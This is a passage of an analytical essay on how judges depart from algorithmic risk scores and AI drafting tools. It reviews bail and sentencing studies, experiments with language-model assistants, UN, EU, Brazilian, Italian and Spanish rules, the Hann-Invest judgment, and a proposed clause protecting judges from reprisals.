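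2. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%, which gives an estimate of misconduct if judges had released everyone in the group.
3. Repeat this for other scores, until there is an estimate for the tool at every release rate that a judge actually used.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they departed from it, while the remaining 10% did better. Departures raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, at the judges' existing release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than a random draw that released the same share of people. The published version of the paper kept the 90% and 10% figures.

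The surprising comparison with chance comes partly from two numbers. Among the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released. The judges therefore released a group slightly riskier than average. But these are rates per person released, and releasing everyone would still have produced more misconduct in total, about 14.7 cases per 100 defendants compared with roughly 13.2 under the judges, because more people would have been free.

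The standard error on the 69% is 14 points, so the true share could be well under half of judges or nearly all of them. The 90% is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to identify its good and bad judges, but the differences between judges are not just luck. When the researchers split the data in two, a judge whose first-half cases suggested a misconduct rate one point above the tool's was about 0.7 points above it in the second half.

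Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests separately, so the judges' performance is not explained by their caring more about violence than about missed hearings. When each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. A concern for racial fairness does not explain the results either. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool among defendants with the same underlying risk, but the more accurate judges also tended to be the fairer ones. The test is fair in this city because the law there forbids judges to consider anything except the risk of misconduct, but it would not be fair at sentencing.

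### What the better judges notice

The better judges and the rest departed at similar rates, for defendants who looked similar on the factors that the tool uses. This suggests that the departure rate is a poor guide to the quality of departures. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict performance either. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement. Judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

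The difference seems to come from how judges use information that the tool lacks. In this city they receive a report that describes the charges in detail and includes the defendant's address and notes from a pretrial officer. In about 10% of cases the officer flags an aggravating factor, usually a perceived threat to the community. The weaker judges gave this flag too little weight and gave too much to an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly.

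Weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. They also relied more on money bail, while the better judges more often ordered counselling or addiction treatment. In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances when setting money bail. The weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

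These findings about behaviour are more tentative than the 90% figure. Angelova and colleagues placed a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that the judge did worse than the tool was below 90%. That threshold is generous, so some judges in the group probably do no better than the tool. The researchers also did not test teaching judges to ignore out-of-state addresses, though the idea seems sensible.

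### Why the two studies disagree

Judges made better decisions than the tool in Dane County, but most judges did worse than the tool in the mid-Atlantic city, partly because the two studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including the local rule that converted scores into recommendations for cash bail. That rule recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank people well by risk even if its cut-off for recommending cash bail is too low. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the tool at the same release rate, so they tested only the ranking.

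If judges keep departing in one direction because the cut-off is too harsh, the county can change the cut-off, but a new cut-off will not help if judges are ranking people badly.

The judges also had different information. In Dane County, they had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers on each side sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor. Better-informed judges would plausibly depart more wisely, but the tools and places also differed, and neither study isolates the effect of information.

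### Simulated gains and racial differences

The best-known argument for following algorithms more closely comes from a 2018 study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, described in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review. Kleinberg's team trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and simulated letting it choose whom to release. The model could have cut either the crime rate, measured mainly by missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Racial disparities also fell.

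These gains are upper limits from a simulation in which the model replaced judges altogether. They depend on the law having allowed judges to consider only the risks of flight and rearrest, and on cases having been randomly assigned to stricter and more lenient judges. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try different assumptions about how they would have behaved if released. No court obtained these gains by giving judges a recommendation, and the Dane County trial suggests that judges may change too few decisions to produce similar gains.

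The study is more persuasive about where judges go wrong. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those at 48%. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, apparently because it applied their habits more consistently.

In 2024 Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. According to the review, he estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred improved results. Replacing every decision did not clearly improve them, because the outcome depended on the relative weight given to detention and misconduct. His 20% is a minimum under cautious assumptions, so it does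 not contradict the 90% in the mid-Atlantic city, but both figures depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions.

The main evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, which in 2003 introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. According to the review, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards more lenient sentences, while race predicted departures towards longer sentences for Black defendants. The racial difference suggests that bias affected some of the departures. Leniency towards young offenders is harder to classify as a mistake, because many people think youth should count in an offender's favour at sentencing even though it raises the predicted risk.

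Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would happen if judges always followed the tool. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Because of the selective labels problem, that assumption may not hold, so this result deserves less weight than the bail studies.

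Racial effects varied by place. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found that the PSA did not substantially change racial gaps in judges' decisions, though it may have widened the gap between men and women by encouraging judges to be lenient towards women and strict towards high-risk men. Virginia's experience suggests that a court that protects departures without checking their pattern by race could protect some biased ones.

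### Little sign of over-reliance, so far

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too much on risk tools, since judges often depart from the recommendations and, in Virginia, the recommendations lost influence over time. Other evidence in their review also suggests that the tools have modest effects. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction after algorithmic advice only 7% of the time.

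However, frequent departures do not rule out automation bias, in which judges follow a wrong recommendation in cases they would have decided correctly alone. The Dane County trial comes closer to testing for this. Seeing a recommendation for cash bail made judges more likely to impose it, but their overall error rate did not detectably rise. This is reassuring about the PSA, though the trial's margin of error was wide.

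This evidence is much less reassuring about newer AI, because none of the tools in these studies wrote a page of fluent reasons or answered follow-up questions.

### Experiments with language models

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, while sympathy influenced the judges. In their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the model reached the legally correct outcome every time, and judges did so 52% of the time. If models apply clear rules this reliably, a judge who departs from a model's answer on such a rule should probably check the law again. But neither experiment shows what judges do when they can see a model's answer.

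The closest evidence on that comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant to check whether a creditor had met the legal requirements for winning against a defendant who never responded. For each requirement, it recommended "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quoted the supporting passage from the file. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without.

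Students who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right. This is the kind of automation bias that the bail studies could not isolate. Accuracy improved most clearly on points that required searching through pages of evidence, such as the date of the last payment, where errors fell by 47%. When creditors had asked for too much money, assisted students rejected 94% of the requests and unassisted students rejected 61%. But there were only 18 such defects, and overall accuracy on that requirement barely changed.

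On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm alone. One likely reason is that students could check facts in the file, such as the date of a last payment, while a bail judge cannot look up whether someone will come to court. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's own attorneys average about four. The study therefore supports departures from checkable recommendations by people with time to check them, but it does not show that busy judges would do as well.

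The largest of these experiments, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 sitting trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. Most received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani case law and statutes before it answers, and training in how to use it. A second group received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and a third received only the general course.

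Courts with more trained users resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of a district's judges had the tool and the training, the increase was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year. If the whole increase came from those judges, each would have had to resolve roughly 30% more cases, which seems a lot for an assistant they used mainly to look up law and improve their writing. The appeal rate did not rise and may have fallen slightly. In comparisons of judgments by the same judge before and after the experiment, a language model chose the later one as better 59% of the time for trained users and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other.

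These results are encouraging about speed, but the trial's main results do not include how often judges rejected JudgeGPT's output or caught its mistakes. Appeals are a poor substitute for those measures because a losing party may not notice an error that the judge missed, or may lack the money to challenge it, and Pakistan's higher courts will take years to rule.

In about a fifth of their requests in the chat logs, judges asked JudgeGPT to do substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order without much input from them. These cases are harder to check because there may be no independent judgment to compare with JudgeGPT's output. A judge who asks for the decision first may never form their own view, unlike a bail judge who disagrees with a risk score after reading the file.

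## Deciding whether departures need protection

The evidence on departures is mixed, so the case for a special rule protecting them has to hold even if judges are sometimes wrong. The best-known such rule comes from the UN Secretary-General.

### What the United Nations has said

The Secretary-General's report to the UN General Assembly, *Human rights in the administration of justice* (2024), cites UNESCO's view that automation bias is one of the greatest threats from AI in the justice system, and adds that this bias may make human involvement ineffective. The report concludes that a judge's departure from any assisted or automated decision "should not be subject to any form of reprisal, sanction, inspection or disciplinary regime".

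That sentence is in the analysis, at paragraph 20, and the Secretary-General does not repeat it in his formal recommendations. In the closest one, he asks states to consider laws on AI in legal proceedings and to have regulations that protect the judiciary's independence. A year later, Satterthwaite listed the dangers he had identified, including reprisals against judges who depart from algorithmic recommendations. Her recommendations deal with other matters, such as letting judges decide which tools to adopt. A legislator can therefore cite the Secretary-General's reasoning to support a no-reprisal rule, but cannot say that either report formally recommends one.

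The Secretary-General asked states to stop using AI in risk assessments for bail and parole until the authorities can show that it respects fair trial, liberty and other rights. A state that followed this advice would need to protect judges only when they depart from the recommendations of tools shown to respect those rights.

### The argument in steps

The Secretary-General moved straight from automation bias to protection, which leaves a gap. A judge who trusts a score too much is not afraid to reject it, and a promise of no reprisals would not change her mind. The argument needs a further claim about fear:

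1. Judges tend to defer to tools.
2. Fear of reprisal makes them defer more.
3. A judge who cannot safely disagree with a tool provides no safeguard against its errors.
4. So the law must protect disagreement.

Evidence from American bail courts gives little support to the claim that judges generally defer to algorithmic recommendations. Kentucky judges departed from the state's recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered. In Dane County, showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with its recommendations by less than six percentage points.

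*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) describes a different situation in Spain. Martínez Cristóbal cites an audit of VioGén, a tool that estimates the danger to women who report violence by a partner. The audit found that police officers changed only about 5% of the ratings, but officers may only raise a rating and must write an extra report to do so. He also describes the Catalan judges who supervise prison sentences as almost completely deferential to RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risks, though he has no count of their decisions. He reports that workers in general accept an algorithm's advice 70–90% of the time. But Dane County's judges agreed with the PSA 70% of the time without having seen it, so a figure in that range does not by itself show deference.

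The argument needs only the weaker claim that some judges, in some cases, will accept a wrong recommendation they would otherwise have rejected. A few of the law students who reviewed debt cases in Los Angeles did this.

The evidence that fear matters is better, though mostly indirect. Kentucky judges became more lenient when the state recommended leniency, and bail judges elsewhere followed detention recommendations more closely just before an election. Martínez Cristóbal describes the same uneven blame among Spanish officials, who can blame the protocol for any harm if they followed the tool. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, similarly thinks legal liability may push judges towards AI recommendations. Neither writer measured the effect, and respondents in the American survey experiments did not reliably blame judges less for agreeing with an algorithm.

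A bigger difficulty is that the clearest evidence of judges' fear involves voters. A no-reprisal rule can stop a court president from transferring a judge or an evaluator from marking her down, but not an election opponent from buying an advertisement against her. None of the studies described so far measured how often judges follow a recommendation because they fear discipline, an inspection or a transfer.

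Even a frightened judge provides some safeguard. In the simplified model of bail decisions, a detention recommendation lowered the maximum risk a judge would accept for release from 20% to 12.5%. She would still release a defendant whose risk she puts at 5%, but she would detain those she puts between 12.5% and 20%, whom she would have released without the tool.

So fear weakens the safeguard mainly in close cases, and mainly by discouraging releases. This is still serious, because a judge's own reading of the file should matter most in close cases. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. Martínez Cristóbal argues that such oversight becomes a fiction if the institution does not protect reasoned disagreement, because the official's signature then only makes the tool's output look lawful.

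With these corrections, the argument supports protecting judges in courts where officials can harm their position. It does not show that protection is enough. Satterthwaite warns that judges cannot verify the output of some tools, and that repeating a tool's work by hand would cancel the time it saves.

### Objections to protecting departures

Protecting departures looks unwise if most of them are mistakes. In the mid-Atlantic city, most seem to have been mistakes, and departures raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. If a no-reprisal rule led to a tenth more departures there, and the extra ones were as harmful as the rest, the rate would rise by about another 0.24 points. For every 10,000 people released, about 24 more would miss a hearing or face a new arrest.

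That drawback would justify leaving judges afraid only if fear prevented bad departures but not good ones. The election study suggests that fear does not do this, since judges complied more before a vote but the number of missed hearings and arrests hardly changed. In Dane County, the judges' own decisions were also better than the tool's recommendations on two of the measures. A court that does not know whether its departures help or harm has no grounds to assume that discouraging them will help. Protecting judges also leaves their orders open to appeal.

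Prejudice is harder to deal with. Judges in Virginia were more likely to depart towards longer sentences when the defendant was Black, and the Secretary-General's wording has no exception for departures made because of race. Any workable rule needs one, because a judge who detains people because of their race commits misconduct whatever the tool recommended. But a biased departure can look like an unbiased one, and the pattern may appear only across hundreds of cases. If a ban on "inspection" stopped a court from looking for such patterns, the rule would protect prejudiced departures.

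Tools can be biased too, so a departure may correct an error that a judge who was afraid to depart would pass on. Satterthwaite cites an analysis which found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. According to Martínez Cristóbal, auditors found that RisCanvi made more errors about foreign prisoners, women and people under 30.

Another objection is that like cases should be treated alike. Popotas makes this point about judges who each choose their own AI tools, but it also applies to departures. If two defendants have the same scores but only one judge follows the recommendation, one defendant may be released and the other detained. Sometimes this is plainly unfair. The weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city detained low-risk people more often after hearing an unrelated violent case, and no rule about reprisals would prevent that.

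However, two people with the same score are alike only in the things the tool counts. If one of them has threatened a witness, a judge who treats them identically is ignoring a relevant difference. The United Nations report also quotes the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, as requiring an "individualized determination" before a court detains anyone awaiting trial. A court that penalised judges for departing would discourage them from making that determination. Appeals can make decisions more consistent without threatening anyone's job.

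Judges may already have the protection they need. The UN's basic principles forbid interference from any source. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts, adopted in December 2025, begin with the principle that judicial power belongs exclusively to the courts and that everyone has access to a human judge.

Spain relies on general principles of this kind. *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), issued by the country's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, sets out how judges may use AI. AI output may not constrain their freedom of judgement, directly or indirectly. Systems may draft a ruling only when the judge wants one, and the judge must be able to rewrite all of it. She must review the draft personally, completely and critically before signing, and she alone is responsible for the result. Judges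 who break these rules may face liability under the law on the judiciary.

The council included no clause on reprisals for departures. It may hardly need one for drafts, because a judge can discard a draft without breaking any of the instruction's rules but would break several by signing it unread. In the prison courts, by contrast, the pressure that Martínez Cristóbal describes comes from what happens to a judge if a prisoner whom RisCanvi rated high-risk commits a violent crime while on leave.

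General principles help least when nobody admits the reason for a decision. A court president who moves a judge to another division is unlikely to write that the judge rejected too many scores, and an evaluation can mark a judge down for slow cases without mentioning departures. A specific rule that makes departure an improper ground for a transfer or a poor evaluation gives the judge something definite to invoke. If existing law does this and an independent body enforces it, a second rule adds little.

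The last objection is that judges who agree with the tool would go unprotected. Suppose two judges each release a man who then commits a serious crime. The tool recommended detention in one case and release in the other. Under the Secretary-General's wording, nobody may discipline or even inspect the judge who rejected the recommendation, but the judge who followed the tool has no such protection, though she may have read the file just as carefully.

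A judge who follows an algorithm's recommendation may not need protection if she can blame the software, but the evidence that she can is mixed. Martínez Cristóbal's account of officials supports the idea. However, a Spanish judge who signs an AI draft remains fully responsible for it, and respondents in the first American survey blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm more than one who decided alone. Even where judges can avoid blame this way, they may not deserve to. Auditors found that RisCanvi's full assessment missed 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, so a judge who relied on a low rating had weak evidence for doing so.

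One-sided protection could also distort decisions. When *d* is 1, a judge in the model releases when the risk is below 1/*c*, where *c* is her loss from a visible failure. Suppose *c* is 3 after a release recommendation, and very strong protection for departures cuts it from 8 to 2 after a detention recommendation.

| Tool's recommendation | *c* | Threshold | Defendant with a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
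| Release | 3 | 33% | Detain |
| Detention | 2 | 50% | Release |

This judge departs regardless of what the tool recommends. The numbers are invented, and few rules would protect departures so strongly, but the example shows how a rule meant to free judges from a tool could give them a reason to contradict it. A judge who expects criticism could also take the easier route of adding one phone call to the recommended conditions and claiming to have departed.

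### Three possible positions

A court or legislature can leave departures to the general law, protect departures alone, or give judges the same protection whether they follow a recommendation or depart from it.

| Position | Facts about a court that favour it |
|---|---|
| No special rule | Judges have secure posts; discipline excludes legal error; an independent body controls transfers and evaluations; unpopular rulings have not led to reprisals |
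| Protection for departures only | Departing has official consequences and following has none; a statute or firm custom already shields judges who follow |
| Equal protection for following and departing | Officials can harm a judge for either choice; judges answer personally for AI-assisted rulings; departures are hard to identify |

Having no special rule suits a court where judges are already safe. It may also be the realistic choice where voters are the only danger, since neither kind of protection would apply to voters.

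Protecting only departures makes most sense where the system singles them out, for example if a court's software reported only unusual rulings to a supervisor.

Giving departures special protection also requires someone to decide what counts as a departure, which is difficult when the tool gives only a risk score or the judge has rewritten its draft. A judge facing a complaint would first have to prove that she had disagreed with the tool, perhaps long after the draft was gone. If she has the same protection whether or not she follows the tool, no one has to decide whether she departed from it.

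For most courts that need a rule, it is therefore better to protect judges equally whether they follow a recommendation or depart from it. This addresses the argument about fear by removing the official penalty for departing, and it gives judges no reason to disagree for show. The main worry is that it could protect judges who approve everything, but a court can protect a judge's decision to follow a recommendation and still discipline her for signing without reading the file.

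### A judge who departs often and badly

A hypothetical bail judge departs from the tool's recommendation in 40% of her cases. She reads every file and shows no sign of prejudice, but she gives too much weight to out-of-state addresses, as the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city did. She releases 300 people a year, of whom 18% miss a hearing or face a new arrest. With the tool deciding at the same release rate, the estimated share is 15.6%.

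One year's figures do not even establish that she is worse than the tool. With 300 releases, the standard error on her 18% is about 2.2 percentage points, so luck could easily explain a gap of 2.4. She would need about 1,000 releases, or more than three years, for the gap to reach twice the standard error, even ignoring the uncertainty in the estimate for the tool.

Without a special rule, what happens to her depends on the local law and on who is angry about her decisions. Where the grounds for removal are as loose as North Carolina's, a critic could call three years of such decisions a persistent failure, although hers is not wilful. Where judges have secure tenure, she might hear nothing and never learn that she is misreading addresses.

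If the law adopts the Secretary-General's wording and protects only departures, the judge keeps her post. But if "inspection" is read broadly, the law would also stop the court from finding out why her decisions go wrong. A colleague who decides equally badly by following an overly harsh grid could still lose a promotion for it.

Protecting both judges equally keeps them in their posts and lets the court try to improve their work. Popotas points out that independence does not exempt judges from evaluation, which should aim to raise the quality of justice and identify training needs. The court could show this judge how poorly an out-of-state address predicts missed hearings and new arrests, and show her colleague where the grid is too harsh. Nobody has tested whether such feedback works on bail judges, so she may carry on as before.

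If she does, she is still making errors in good faith, and the remedy is still an appeal. It would be misconduct if she stopped reading the files or knowingly refused to apply the law, just as it would be if a judge who always followed the tool did so. While appeals are pending, some people she detained will be in jail when they should be at home. A court that adopts equal protection should therefore check how long its bail appeals take, because an appeal that succeeds after three months in jail comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

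## Writing the protective rule

Anyone drafting a rule to protect judges equally, whether they follow a tool or depart from it, should first find out how the law already protects them. Judges in most democracies have substantial protection, but little of it was written with software in mind and much of it is hard to enforce.

### What existing law already gives

The UN's 1985 Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary prohibit interference in general and address most of the ways an official could punish a judge. Promotion should depend on objective factors such as ability and integrity, and the authorities may remove a judge only for incapacity or for behaviour that makes the judge unfit for office. But the principles are guidance to governments, so a judge who loses a promotion can cite them but usually cannot base a lawsuit on them.

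The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, is more specific in its 2010 recommendation on judges, CM/Rec(2010)12. The recommendation covers independence from outside pressure and, separately, from pressure within the judiciary. It asks states not to hold judges liable, in civil suits or disciplinary proceedings, for how they interpret the law, assess facts or weigh evidence, except for malice or gross negligence. A judge who reads the file, gives a high risk score little weight and turns out to be wrong has only weighed evidence. This text is also advice to governments, though national courts and the European Court of Human Rights can draw on it.

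Judgments of the EU's Court of Justice bind member states. In July 2021 the Court found against Poland, partly because its disciplinary rules let the authorities treat the content of a ruling as an offence. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice rules withdrawal of cases from a judge* describes a later Polish case, in which a judge in Słupsk had about 70 cases withdrawn in October 2021. In March 2025 the Court held that such a withdrawal must be justified and must rest on "objective and precise criteria". A rule that mentions only dismissal and demotion would not protect a judge whose cases are withdrawn after she departs from a recommendation, because she may keep her rank and salary.

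Civil suits are a smaller danger. The Basic Principles call for personal immunity from claims for damages over judicial acts, and in the United States that immunity is nearly absolute. The Supreme Court held in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that a judge keeps it even for a malicious act, unless the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. If a released defendant kills someone, the victim's family therefore cannot win damages from the judge. Immunity does not cover transfers, evaluations or discipline, so a new clause should concentrate on those.

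### The Hann-Invest judgment

These guarantees mostly protect a judge's position. In *Hann-Invest* (2024), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges had lost control of their own rulings, although nobody had demoted or disciplined them.

The case came from Croatia's Commercial Court of Appeal, where three panels of three judges had each unanimously decided an appeal in an insolvency matter. The judges signed their decisions and sent them to the court's registration service, which had to register a decision before the parties could receive it. A "registrations judge", appointed by the court's president, refused to register the decisions and returned each one with a letter explaining why he disagreed.

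In the first case he pointed to earlier rulings that contradicted the panel's decision, although another earlier ruling supported it. In the second he relied on two contrary rulings that other panels had adopted after this panel had decided, while its decision was still unregistered. In the third he cited no other ruling. That panel met again, considered his letter and kept its result. He then took the question to a meeting of the court's commercial section, which adopted a "legal position" in his favour, and the case went back to the panel to be decided accordingly. The parties did not know that he or the meeting had any part in their case.

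The registrations judge could refuse to release the panel's decision, which proved to be enough, but he could not replace it with his own. Sanz-Caballero (2025) describes him as able to override the panel, which is not strictly accurate.

The Court ruled against both parts of the system. It held that judges need protection from "undue influence from within the court concerned" as well as from governments, and that only the panel that heard a case may make the final decision in it. No legislation gave the registrations judge power over the content of rulings. He intervened after the panel had deliberated, without having heard the case, and no clear criteria limited when he could do so. The section meeting had similar faults. Most of the judges at it had not heard the case, the law also allowed professors to attend, and the parties could not put their arguments to it. The Court added that the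 mere prospect of such a meeting was likely to influence a panel's decision.

The Court accepted Croatia's aim of consistent case law as legitimate and described a lawful way to pursue it. A judge outside the first panel may refer a case to a larger panel of the same court if the first panel has not yet deliberated, legislation clearly sets out when a referral is possible, and the parties can take part before the larger panel. The first panel can always make such a referral itself.

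The Court could have decided otherwise. Bačić Selanec and Petrić note in *New Frontiers for Article 19(1) TEU* that it went against the opinion of its Advocate General, the independent adviser who proposes a solution in such cases. Organising the courts is a national responsibility, but the third case is hard to reconcile with the argument that a registry check of this sort is routine administration. In that case, the registrations judge had no conflicting ruling to point to and simply preferred another answer.

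The reasoning in Hann-Invest extends quite easily to a court that compares rulings with a tool's recommendation or with the usual pattern, although the case involved no software.

| What the court does | Closest point in Hann-Invest | Likely result in an EU country |
|---|---|---|
| Shows an alert only to the judge, before signing | None, since nobody else intervenes | Lawful |
| Holds a departure until a colleague approves it | The registrations judge | Unlawful |
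| Lets a meeting order the judge to change the ruling | The section meeting | Unlawful |
| Refers a case to a larger panel before deliberation, under a clear statute, with the parties taking part | The permitted referral | Lawful |
| Issues the ruling, then alerts the judge's supervisor | Indirect influence | Unsettled |

The lawful referral has limited use for policing departures, because software can detect a departure only after the judge has reached a decision, when it is too late for an outsider to refer the case. A court could still use software to find conflicting case law when a case arrives, and refer the case then.

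A supervisor's alert is difficult to assess because it leaves the ruling unchanged and could be defended as not interfering in the case. But the Court also held that the rules on judges' status must exclude "types of influence which are more indirect", and a judge who knows that each departure is reported to her evaluator is under that kind of influence. The argument is strongest where the person who receives the alert can also affect her career.

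Hann-Invest applies to courts in EU countries that may have to rule on EU law. It does not protect American bail judges, though a legislature anywhere could adopt the distinction it draws. A rule against reprisals would not have helped the Croatian panels, so a good clause has to protect the ruling as well as the judge.

### Rules written for judicial AI

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* notes that many jurisdictions have published guidance on AI for judges. This guidance came after people in justice systems had started using the tools. In a 2023 survey cited in UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), 44% of people working in justice systems already used tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

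UNESCO published the final version of its *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* on 3 December 2025. According to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*, they aim to make courts more efficient and accessible without undermining human judgment, fairness or fundamental rights. Guidelines can shape what a court asks of a supplier or teaches its judges, but they give a judge who has been transferred no enforceable right, so a legislature would still have to write its own rule.

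Five other texts can be compared on the three points that matter here.

| Text | Are outputs non-binding? | Does the judge decide? | Does it expressly bar reprisals for departures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations Secretary-General's report, 2024 | Implied | Implied | Yes, but only as advice |
| CCJE Opinion 26, 2023 | Implied | Yes | No |
| CNJ Resolution 615, Brazil, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
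| Law 132, Italy, 2025 (article 15, on the courts) | Implied | Yes | No |
| Instruction 2/2026, Spain | Yes | Yes | No |

Of these, only the Secretary-General mentions reprisals. He cites sources in footnotes for the danger of automation bias but none for the sentence against reprisals, so it appears to be his own conclusion.

In *Moving forward* (2023), the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, insisted that only judges may make decisions, "explicitly and implicitly", and that nobody should use technology to predict how an individual judge will decide. It also warned that efficiency targets could become a basis for improper criticism of judges who miss them, and that a tool showing what most judges do could strengthen the trend it reports, as more judges follow it and their rulings feed back into the figures. The CCJE did not propose a rule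 about discipline or promotion to address these risks, and its opinion is only advisory.

Brazil's rules are binding on its courts and far more detailed. The National Justice Council's (CNJ) *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires that AI systems not bind judges to a proposed solution and that judges be able to correct it. The judge remains fully responsible for the decision. The resolution also bans tools that assess people's characteristics or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as a basis for judicial decisions. Read literally, that would exclude at least the PSA's new-arrest score, so the AI outputs that Brazilian judges depart from are probably mostly drafts, summaries and search results.

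Article 40 of the resolution provides for monitoring "sem caráter disciplinar" (without a disciplinary character) of people who develop or use AI in breach of the rules. It does not concern judges who reject an output, though a quick reader could think it does. Even for the people it covers, the protection is weak, because the monitoring committee may pass its findings to whichever body has power to act.

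An annex to the same resolution raises a more serious problem. It covers software that detects "desvios de padrões decisórios" (deviations from patterns of decision), which is essentially the Chinese alert about unusual rulings. The council classed this software as low risk, provided that it does not replace human assessment and that courts use it for internal support and to make case law uniform. Low-risk tools need periodic review but not the impact assessment required for high-risk tools. A Brazilian judge is free to reject a draft, but her court may run software that flags her rulings as unusual. The council did not specify who may see the results or forbid their use in a judge's evaluation. The resolution would therefore not stop a court from punishing a judge for rulings the software flags, though nothing suggests that any Brazilian court has done so.

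Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 reserves for the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, on facts and evidence, and on the measures to adopt. It does not cover what may happen to a judge afterwards. It also lets the Ministry of Justice authorise AI in the ordinary courts until the EU's AI Act is fully in force. A ministry that picks the tool can affect thousands of rulings without contacting any judge. The United Nations report warned that executive influence over a courtroom tool's training data or design could call a court's independence into question, and the CCJE wanted judges involved in buying, designing and controlling such tools.

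In *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, Galgani (2026) finds deep uncertainty about how the Italian law should be interpreted and applied. Italy's judicial council (CSM) tried to fill in some of the detail with its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), based on principles that include judges' autonomy in deciding. The council had already adopted an opinion on the bill on 25 September, eight days after Parliament gave its final approval.

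These texts all leave the decision to the judge, but none specifies what her court president is forbidden to do when he dislikes it.

### A model clause

The clause below is a starting point for a legislature or a body that can make binding court rules. Either would need to adapt it to local law.

> 1. No output binds a judge.
>
> 2. Nobody may subject a judge to a reprisal because of the content of a decision, whether the decision follows an output, departs from one or was made without one.
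>
> 3. Nobody may delay, return or withhold a decision, or require approval for it, because it departs from an output.
>
> 4. "Judge" means anyone who exercises judicial power, including lay, temporary and administrative judges. "Output" means any prediction, recommendation, draft, summary, list of similar cases or alert that software produces about a case. "Reprisal" includes discipline, removal, refusal to renew a term, transfer, withdrawal of cases, lost promotion, a worse evaluation, an inspection prompted by the content of a decision, and a threat of any of these.
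>
> 5. This clause does not prevent appeals, discipline for misconduct on grounds that would apply if no tool existed, or reviews of cases chosen without regard to whether the judge followed an output.
>
> 6. If officials take a measure listed in paragraph 4 against a judge within 12 months of learning of a complaint, public criticism or an alert about the judge's decision, they must prove that they would have taken it anyway.
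>
> 7. A body independent of those officials must decide the judge's complaint within 60 days. It may suspend the measure in the meantime, and may cancel it and restore the judge's position. A decision withheld in breach of paragraph 3 must be issued at once.

The rule defines a judge by function because titles vary. Ten members of Congress demanded the removal of Teresa Stokes, a magistrate, after a release in Charlotte. A rule that listed only "judges" might leave her out, although she decides who goes to jail. Temporary judges need the clause most, because an official can get rid of one by letting the term run out. An administrative judge may work for the department whose decisions she reviews. The definition excludes court staff who calculate scores, because they don't decide cases.

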